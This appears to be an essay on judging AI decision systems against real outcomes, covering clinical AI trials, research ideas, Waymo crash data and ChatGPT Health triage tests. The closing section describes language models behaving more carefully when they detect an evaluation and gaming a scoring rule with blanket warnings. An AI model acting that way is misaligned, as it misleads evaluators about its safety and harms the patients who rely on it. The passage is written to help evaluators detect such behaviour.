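Two soldiers from different units might have equally serious injuries when a helicopter has only one place left. Each unit's medic would put his own soldier first. If each medic compares a system aligned with him to a baseline and prefers the aligned system every time, both systems score 100%, even though they give opposite answers about who gets the place. The scores show that each system satisfies its medic, but they don't help decide which soldier should go.

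The soldier left behind could reasonably object that the medic had no right to favour his own unit. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. Aligning a system with such a medic could therefore make it less acceptable while raising its score in a delegation test. Human medics may have the same bias, but software could apply it in every case and across many units.

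Responsibility can also be a reason to follow a particular person's priorities. DARPA gives the example of a surgeon in command of a field hospital. She would probably be responsible for decisions made there, including those of any autonomous system, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for decisions based on priorities she rejects. But her responsibility gives her a claim to set priorities only within law and medical ethics, so she could not simply favour whomever she likes.

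DARPA's other example is software modelled on a group of respected experts and used by medics throughout the military. This would prevent individual medics from imposing their own preferences, but whoever selects the experts would effectively set the policy. If most of the experts favoured their own units, an algorithm that closely matched their decisions would still get a high alignment score.

When treatment affects only one patient, that patient is the most natural person to align an AI with. McVay and colleagues list software that takes account of a patient's lifestyle and treatment priorities as a possible future use. Aligning with the patient doesn't solve triage, because each casualty has a reason to want to go first.

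Evaluators should therefore decide which attributes a system may express before measuring whether people prefer it. Military lawyers and medical ethicists could rule out affiliation focus, for example, but let medics differ on whether to search for more casualties or stay with those they have already found. Evaluators could then repeat the delegation test for the remaining attributes with medics from other units and with soldiers who might become casualties, and report each group's results separately. If medics choose a system 85% of the time but potential casualties choose it only 40%, the medics' preference isn't enough to justify using it.

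## Checking judges' verdicts against real results

People who run blind tests usually hope that the decisions judges prefer also work better. A few studies have collected both expert verdicts and results, so this can be checked. The clinical studies, from Nigeria and Kenya, tested AI advice to health workers who were free to ignore it, so they are much weaker evidence about an AI that decides alone than about people with AI support. Two other studies followed research ideas from the proposal to the finished experiment.

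### Two panels of doctors in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a language model at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each patient first saw a community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma and is sometimes the main provider in rural public clinics. The worker wrote a care plan, then revised it after receiving the model's comments. Because the same worker wrote both plans for the same patient, any difference between them should come from the advice or the chance to think again.

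A physician at the clinic examined each patient again and chose the treatment, rather than following either of the worker's two plans. This kept the patients safe, but it also means the study can't show whether AI advice made anyone healthier. The physician later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia are the nearest thing to a result, and they serve as a reference standard for the worker's choices.

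The study covers 660 visits. In the first weeks, a software error always showed physicians the unassisted plan first. Physicians tended to judge the first plan more harshly, so for these ratings Abaluck and colleagues use only the 491 later visits, in which the order was random. Of those visits, 450 have complete ratings.

The researchers used four standards: ratings by the physician who had examined the patient, similarity to that physician's own plan, laboratory results, and ratings by academic physicians who read the notes blind. The table gives one measure for each, and also shows the examining physicians' ratings for only the patients whom the academic physicians assessed. The 95% intervals are calculated from the reported standard errors.

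| Measure | Without AI advice | Change with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error, on-site physicians (450 patients) | 64.2% | −0.9 points (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| Plan omits something the physician prescribed (660 patients) | 65.6% | −1.4 points (−3.0 to 0.2) |
| Wrong treatment for one of the three tested conditions | 7.4% | −0.4 points (−1.2 to 0.4) |
| Plan contains an error, academic physicians (59 patients) | 63.4% | −15.8 points (−24.4 to −7.2) |
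| Plan contains an error, on-site physicians (same 59 patients) | 93.2% | −3.6 points (−13.0 to 5.8) |

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they reported that the advice had helped them provide better care. But the on-site physicians saw only small gains. Plans that left out a necessary drug became 2.5 percentage points less common, while tests of no clinical use rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

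The academic physicians saw a much larger improvement, but the 59 patients were not a random sample. Abaluck and colleagues chose cases in which the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a big difference between the two plans. The gap between the panels on errors is also uncertain. It is about 12 points, with a margin of roughly 13 if the two panels' ratings are independent. The panels differ more clearly on which plan would do less harm. The academic physicians chose the assisted plan 25 points more often than the unassisted one, while the on-site physicians chose it 7 points less often.

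Failed blinding is unlikely to explain why the on-site physicians saw so little benefit. When they guessed which plan was assisted, they were right 58% of the time, so some plans contained clues. But they gave better ratings to plans they believed the AI had influenced, which would have made the benefit look larger.

Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. One woman, for example, had a painful joint in her leg and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model commented first on her blood pressure, although its instructions described this as a low priority in most cases. The academic physicians gave the assisted plans far more credit for such changes than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, but a physician who had talked to the patient might have doubted that she would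 take tablets for years when she had come about her leg. The study doesn't show which panel was right.

The laboratory results were mixed. The share of patients for whom workers ordered a malaria test without finding malaria fell from 52% to 48%. The equivalent share rose from 7% to 11% for urinary infections and from 8% to 13% for anaemia. Workers missed about as many true cases as before. One of the 27 extra anaemia tests was positive. Testing 27 patients at random from the same group would have found about three cases, although with such small numbers the difference could be due to chance.

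### Better plans but similar failure rates in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that reviews a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave the tool to a random half of its clinical officers, health workers with three years' training who provide much of Kenya's primary care. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and made the underlying model, GPT-4o. That model is now old.

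The study covers 39,849 visits, but its panel of 108 physicians judged quality in only a random sample of 5,666. They read the records without knowing whether the officer had used AI Consult. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). These figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

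When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients responded.

The raters often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.22 on whether a visit contained a treatment error. Random disagreement usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one, so it is not a good reason to dismiss the improvement. A shared preference for fuller notes would be a more serious problem because it could favor the AI group, whose notes were typically 600 characters long by the end of the study, compared with 490 in the other group.

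A later randomised trial, published in 2026, used patients' results as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm, for example from a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know each patient's group decided which events counted as failures, so this outcome still involves some judgement.

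The physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. According to a University of Birmingham press statement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, they did not know whether the officer had used AI. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes.

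These better ratings did not lead to a clear fall in treatment failures. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions

Based on the raw percentages, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI Consult. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds were 23% lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.77).

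Differences between clinics matter here because Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers instead of patients. The two groups of officers did not see equal numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, whoever provides it, the AI group's raw failure count will be higher for that reason alone.

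An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 fail (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 fail (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 fail (1.0%) |
| Both | 98 of 4,000 fail (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 fail (1.8%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*.

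Something similar probably happened in the trial, although confirming it would require each group's failure rate at each clinic. Differences between officers may also have contributed. Each group had only about 100 failures, so a few officers with many difficult patients could shift the raw percentage. The adjusted figure is the better guide to the tool's effect. The press statement gives only the raw percentages, which could make readers think the AI group did slightly worse.

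The adjusted result still doesn't establish a benefit, because the interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates favour AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is limited evidence of a consistent benefit because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

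The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. It was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. With the same allowance for clustering, a trial would need about 40,000 patients, roughly four times as many as this one enrolled, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 23% reduction in the odds of failure.

The comparison may also understate what the tool can do. The trial began four days after the earlier study stopped collecting data in the same network of clinics. Korom and colleagues had found that officers with AI Consult learned to avoid triggering some of its red warnings. If some of these officers were later in the trial's control group, they may have kept those habits.

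### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Outside medicine, AI research ideas lost their lead over human experts' ideas once people tried them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang first had expert reviewers rate research proposals without knowing their source, and the reviewers rated the AI's proposals as more novel than those of human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers then tested some of these proposals in practice. All of them concerned new ways of prompting language models, and the AI proposals came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old.

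In the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, 24 from the AI and 19 from people, without knowing its source. They could change details such as the dataset but had to keep the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. A new set of 58 expert reviewers then rated the papers blind, on the same 1-to-10 scale.

| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
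|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterwards. With only 43 ideas, the final human lead could be due to chance. Each paper had four or five reviews, so the 181 reviews aren't independent, and the lead is statistically significant on most measures only if they are treated as independent. There is firmer evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, a difference that was statistically significant on all four measures.

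The second verdict is also a judgement. Nobody measured, for example, whether other researchers went on to use the methods. But the second group of reviewers saw experimental results that the first group had to guess. One first-round reviewer called a proposal worthy of acceptance at any conference, assuming the experiments succeeded. In the second round, almost all reviewers considered how well the method had worked, and many noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements that the first reviewers had overlooked.

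Six of the AI proposals also called for expensive evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automated scoring. One reviewer had praised the planned work with native speakers as a possible major contribution. But leaving out all six ideas didn't change the conclusions, so these substitutions explain only a small part of the fall.

Differences in effort may also have played a part. Researchers working on AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for those working on human ideas. But reviewers rated the two groups about equally on code quality and on how faithfully they followed the original idea.

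### How verdicts and results come apart

Judges who read only the notes, as in the emergency study published in *Science*, can't take account of facts that the notes leave out. The best evidence that this matters comes from the Nigerian study, in which the physicians who had met the patients were less impressed by the assisted plans. The AI can't take account of missing facts either. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of the patient along with the worker's plan, its suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's choices. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have taken the plan further from the physician's. Missing facts therefore seem to explain only part of the difference between the AI's suggestions and the physician's plan.

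Judges can also rate care more highly because the notes are fuller or better written, even when the treatment is the same, much as length swayed the lawyers in JudgmentBench. In the Kenyan trial, raters preferred the notes and treatment plans of officers with AI Consult, but these officers were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.48 to 1.55). This subgroup had only 315 patients, so the trial could have missed a real improvement.

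The AI ratings in the 2025 Kenyan study are another reason to suspect that the way notes were written affected the ratings. AI raters found 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while human raters found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be generous to notes that a language model has already checked. Neither Kenyan study separated the writing from the decisions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was only in the notes.

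Advice that experts rate highly does little good if people don't follow it. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red warnings and rated 92% as at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In Nigeria, workers adopted about a third of the model's recommendations and were not very good at choosing among them. Of all the recommendations, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the workers adopted.

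Training and encouragement can help officers act on the tool's warnings. Early in the 2025 study, officers with AI Consult left serious warnings unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't see them. After Penda introduced coaching and feedback, the share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to about 20% in the AI group, compared with 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%, although Penda had also made the tool faster.

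But ignored advice can't explain everything. In the Kenyan trial, the 2,000 ratings were of the final records, which already reflected the officers' decisions to accept or reject the advice. Patients may not have followed the plans in those records, and many of the errors the AI prevented might have done no harm anyway.

The 2025 study provides some evidence for this. Raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits, but about 96% of the patients who responded to the follow-up call were feeling better. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham statement that many illnesses in primary care get better with little treatment. For those illnesses, better reasoning may make very little difference to results.

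A simple formula shows how small the difference could be:

fall in failure rate = errors prevented per patient × chance that an error causes a failure.

In the 2025 study, AI Consult prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. If one error in 50 causes a treatment failure, the failure rate would fall by 0.07 × 0.02 = 0.0014, or about 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall of that size from a base rate of 2% would take close to 300,000 patients, even before allowing for clustering. A trial of 9,000 patients could therefore show no visible change even if the ratings improved greatly.

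Some important results are also too rare or come too late to appear in a trial. The Kenyan trial had only 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths), and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks is also far too short to show most of the benefits of treating high blood pressure. The panels in Nigeria disagreed about such patients, so a trial like the Kenyan one could not have settled the disagreement.

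### When a verdict is the better measure

A verdict can be more informative than an outcome when good evidence already connects a decision with a later result. Suppose trials have shown that a drug prevents strokes in patients like the woman with the painful leg. A physician's judgement that a plan correctly includes the drug is then better evidence of the plan's value than two weeks without a stroke, because nearly all patients would avoid a stroke in that time whatever the plan contained.

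Verdicts also help when luck strongly affects outcomes. If a patient survives a dangerous dose, outcome scoring would count the prescription as a success. A reviewer who knows the safe dose can count the error every time it occurs.

Proxy outcomes can even favor the wrong decision. Korom and colleagues found that about 8% of patients whose treatment included a drug that raters considered inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12% of those who received only appropriate drugs. The researchers suggest that patients were satisfied because they had received the medicine they wanted. A clinic that judged its officers by how many patients went elsewhere might therefore encourage unnecessary prescriptions. A physician's verdict is a better measure of whether a prescription was appropriate.

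Evaluators who have to rely on judges' verdicts can show some judges the original notes and others the same plans in a common format. If the AI wins only among judges who read the original notes, its advantage is probably in the documentation. They could also have another physician examine a random sample of the patients, as in Kano.

Checking whether verdicts predict results is also worthwhile before using them as a substitute. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings for their 2,000 reviewed visits together with the patients' outcomes. Other researchers could then check whether treatment failed more often after poorly rated visits, while allowing for how ill the patients were. If treatment failed after 2% of visits, however, there would be only about 40 failures, so researchers could detect only a strong relationship.

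## Rare, severe and shared errors that a win rate hides

A win rate does not measure the size of each win or loss, so a system can win most comparisons and still do more harm than the experts it beats if a few of its mistakes are disastrous.

Suppose evaluators can measure how much better or worse the AI's decision turns out than the expert's. In 70% of cases the AI is better by 1 unit, which might be a day less of illness. In 29.5% it is worse by 1 unit, and in the remaining 0.5% it causes a loss of 200 units. Its average result per case is

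0.70 × 1 − 0.295 × 1 − 0.005 × 200 = −0.595.

The AI wins 70% of comparisons and loses about 0.6 units per case.

A test may easily miss this. With 220 cases, the size of GDPval's public set, the chance of seeing no disaster is 0.995²²⁰, or about one in three. The AI would then seem to gain about 0.41 units per case, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.53. The interval excludes the true value because it reflects only the variation within the sample, which contains no disasters.

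The conclusion also depends on how bad a disaster is. If a disaster counts as a loss of 50 units instead of 200, the AI comes out ahead, and the two sides tie at 81. Evaluators should therefore ask judges how much harm each decision could do, as well as which decision is better. They should ask this about the experts' decisions as well as the AI's, because experts cause disasters too.

### How many clean cases it takes

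A test without any disasters still limits how common they can be. If disasters have a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

When a system makes no errors in a test, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on its true error rate at about three divided by the number of cases. The emergency study published in *Science* had 76 cases, so a system that made no fatal mistakes in it could still have a true rate of fatal mistakes as high as 3.9%, or about 1 in 25. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

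In the example with the loss of 200, an AI that wins 70% of cases has no net advantage if disasters occur in about 1 case in 500. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 1,500 cases without a disaster, nearly seven times as many as the test had.

Showing that the AI causes fewer disasters than the experts is harder still, because evaluators have to estimate both rates. If experts cause a disaster in 1 case in 10,000 and the AI in 1 in 20,000, a test needs about 470,000 cases for the experts and as many for the AI to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

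The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the system's future work. If evaluators create 30,000 cases by changing the names and ages of 300 patients, they may learn little more than they would from the original 300 cases.

### The miles needed to prove a car safe

Driving is a useful case because governments count both crashes and miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

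That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which takes about 8.8 billion miles. They conclude that test-driving alone can't show that cars are safe enough before companies release them to the public.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that driverless cars would have to drive 5 billion miles to show that their death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. It criticises the bell-curve approximation behind such estimates as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. For example, the approximation gives about 78 million miles for a fleet with an 80% lower death rate, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 43% chance of covering that distance without a death.

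### What Waymo's record covers

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several American cities. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance. The approximate counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Outcome of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
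|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between it and the human figure of 58. If that figure is right, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

Waymo acknowledges that it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and includes them with serious injuries. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

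The comparison is therefore informative about crashes with injuries, including serious ones, but not about deaths on their own. It is also less informative about scrapes and dents, because Waymo has to report even minor contact, while human drivers leave about 60% of crashes that only damage property unreported.

The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

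### Which human drivers?

Waymo's human baseline comes from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas. It excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's taxis drive most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo adjusts for an estimated 32% that people never report. Without that correction, the reduction in these crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

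The baseline covers all drivers, including drunk and tired ones. Waymo says it chose this baseline to measure how its cars affect current road safety. But a passenger choosing between Waymo and a taxi would probably have a sober professional driver in the taxi, and there are no suitable public data on taxis.

Testing against a stricter baseline would take more miles. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Excluding all of those crashes from the human death rate, without adjusting for the miles drunk people drive, would raise the minimum from 275 million miles to about 470 million.

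Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, points out that new cars like Waymo's are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old. This could make the software look better than it is. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which injury claims for its taxis were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for newer ones. The age of the cars therefore explains little of that gap.

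*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) supports the main result. The researchers kept only the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 that described crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

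IIHS is much more critical of the data. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for its competitors. Even the independent study relies on Waymo for the number of miles. Quartz (2026) reports calls for more independent evaluations and notes that the taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results may not apply to country roads or snow.

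Waymo could collect so many miles only by carrying passengers, so most of this evidence arrived after the cars were in use. Simulation can provide some evidence earlier. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is a more efficient way to study fatal crashes than waiting for them to happen, but it covers only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal new kinds that only software would cause.

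### A test made of emergencies

Evaluators can also build a test around dangerous cases. Suppose 1 in 200 people who ask a health chatbot for advice has a particular emergency, and the chatbot misses half of them. A random sample of 220 enquiries would have a 58% chance of containing no missed emergency. A test with 64 such emergencies would contain about 32. Evaluators then have to multiply the failure rate by how common these emergencies are to estimate how many people the errors affect.

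*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used a test of this kind on OpenAI's consumer health tool in January 2026. The study log lists the underlying model as "gpt-5-mini thinking". The main test had 30 medical scenarios, each presented with and without test results or other measurements. The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the prompt contained a remark that might bias the answer. These variations produced 960 answers.

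ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three doctors had agreed on the reference standard. The tool *under-triaged* 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the doctors did.

The 52% figure comes from 33 errors in 64 answers, which covered only two conditions. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. The result shows that ChatGPT Health could fail badly in some emergencies, but two conditions are too few for a good estimate of how often it fails in emergencies generally.

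Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four emergencies with more obvious symptoms, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction. ChatGPT Health recommended immediate care in all 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 would reduce the failure rate from 52% to 17% without any change in the tool's behaviour. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the evaluators include.

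A test for missed emergencies also needs harmless cases, because a system that sent everybody to hospital would never miss an emergency. For patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 65% of answers. No nurses or doctors were given the same cases for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether a telephone helpline would do better.

### The dispute over the 52%

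OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a magazine for British doctors. The researchers had instructed the tool to use only the information provided and to choose a lettered answer even if it would normally ask a question first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much such instructions matter. They gave the basic version of each case to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, twice per model. They used the original prompt and a version in a patient's own words. The models answered the patient version either freely or with a single letter. Two AI judges rated the free answers on the four-level scale. The table shows how many answers recommended immediate emergency care.

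| Case | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free answer | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
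| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Where the table gives two numbers, the AI judges disagreed. Overall, the six models under-triaged in 17% of answers with the original prompt, 50% when they answered freely and 21% when they were given the patient's words and had to answer with a letter.

Much of this variation comes from scoring. In the free answers, the models often told patients with symptoms of ketoacidosis to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood test gave a bad result or they couldn't do one. The AI judges scored this as a visit within 24 to 48 hours. Following the advice might get a patient to hospital in time, but perhaps not if they read only the first sentence.

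The format doesn't always change scores in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Both Claude models were right every time in either format. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a follow-up with smaller, openly available models, found that multiple choice raised two models' scores and lowered a third's.

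The critics also question the reference standard. Their own clinician, who checked a sample of the answers, didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to hospital immediately. This objection is weaker for the version of the case that includes measurements. In that version, the patient had low blood oxygen, raised carbon dioxide and much weaker breathing than usual, and Ramaswamy and colleagues cite asthma guidelines that describe these as signs of approaching respiratory failure.

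The dispute weakens the 52% as a general failure rate, but it doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. When given the original prompt, the six other models always recommended emergency care in the asthma case with measurements, whereas ChatGPT Health usually didn't. It may have been unusually sensitive to the format or worse at this case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test the product itself because it wasn't available in their region. OpenAI also updates it continuously, so the January results may no longer apply.

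### When every copy makes the same mistake

The asthma patient without measurements is a hard case for all seven systems, and most of their answers recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That advice is a mistake under the reference standard but correct according to the critics' clinician. If it is a mistake, systems from three companies share it, and asking a second chatbot would rarely correct it.

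Shared errors are a particular concern when one system replaces many experts. Suppose 10,000 patients a year have a certain complaint, and each has a 1% chance of a serious error in treatment. That averages 100 serious errors a year, whoever treats them. If many doctors treat these patients and err independently, the total will be between about 80 and 120 in most years.

Now suppose copies of one AI treat all 10,000 patients. In 99 years out of 100 they make no serious errors, but in the remaining year a fault causes a serious error with every patient. The average is still 100 serious errors a year, but the total in any one year is either 0 or 10,000.

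Most real cases are somewhere in between. If N is the number of patients, p the chance of an error and ρ the correlation between errors, the standard deviation of the yearly total is

√(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

| Correlation between errors | Average errors per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent doctors) | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 (copies of one AI) | 100 | 995 |

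Even a correlation of 0.01, which evaluators would struggle to detect in a small test, makes the yearly total ten times as variable. Doctors' errors are also correlated to some degree, because many doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines.

The two arrangements produce the same number of errors on average, but a health service that can care for 100 injured patients a year can't suddenly care for 10,000. Second opinions also lose much of their value when both opinions come from the same AI. If two doctors each miss a disease in 10% of patients, independently of each other, both miss it in only 1%, whereas two copies of an AI with the same miss rate that give identical answers both miss it in 10%.

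Some shared errors harm a similar number of people every year. If an AI always misreads one rare blood result, the people it may harm are always those with that result, and going to another hospital with the same system won't help them. But identical errors form a pattern that investigators may notice sooner, and the developer can correct every copy of the system at once. Correcting the same misconception among a thousand doctors usually takes much longer.

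A large test may still reveal little about faults that a new drug or software update triggers. If all 30,000 test cases predate the update, they contain no information about what it will change. Waiting is also inefficient, because even after five years without such a fault, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one in any given year is about 45%.

Waymo's crash record combines many versions of its software. Waymo says that dividing the miles between versions would leave too little data for each, and it checks new versions separately before releasing them. But a good record with earlier versions can't rule out a fault in the next one, and such a fault could affect many cars at once.

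### Behaviour outside the test

Small changes to a case can cause unexpected failures. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis message to people at risk of suicide. In one scenario, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it did so in all 16 answers when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also included measurements such as laboratory results. A test that used only one version of the prompt would have missed this difference.

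Real patients' records vary much more than this. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a test built from 25,174 notes on emergency patients at a large American hospital. DeepSeek-R1, an older language model, chose the same level of urgency as the hospital's staff in 61% of cases. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers triage of real patients the decisive test and writes that human clinicians are currently better at it.

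People may also change their behaviour once a system is in use. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13% of answers when the prompt contained a potentially biasing remark, compared with 3% when it didn't. Nobody in the study was trying to cheat, but someone who wants a particular answer could look for remarks that produce it.

Suppose a bank's AI approves 1,000 loans in a test, and 30 of the borrowers default. After launch, 50 dishonest applicants discover a wording that gets any loan approved, and none of them repays. Adding these 50 loans to the original 1,000 raises the default rate from 3% to 7.6%, although the AI hasn't changed. People can deceive loan officers too, but a trick that works on one officer may fail with the next, whereas one that works on the AI may work in every branch. Evaluators can pay people to look for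 such tricks before launch.

The system may also behave differently in a test than in actual use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite research in which language models changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation. An exam-style prompt with four lettered options is easy to identify as a test. A model that is more careful in tests than in actual use will look safer than it is, and more test cases of the same kind won't correct the error.

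A system can also learn to satisfy the scoring instead of doing the task. If a triage test gives points for any mention of the emergency department, a system can get full marks by adding a warning about when to go there to every answer, including those that tell people with a cold to stay at home. Patients would soon learn to ignore the warning. An evaluator would probably notice the problem by reading a sample of the highest-scoring answers, but not by looking only at the scores.

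It is hard to tell from a system's answers whether it recognised that it was being tested. Evaluators can write some test cases in the style of ordinary requests, mix them with real ones and compare the results with those from the formal test. If a system makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of the formal cases and 4% of the disguised ones, the 4% figure is the better guide to how it performs in ordinary use. Similar results on both are reassuring only if the system can't recognise the disguised cases, so evaluators should also check whether it can pick them out when asked.

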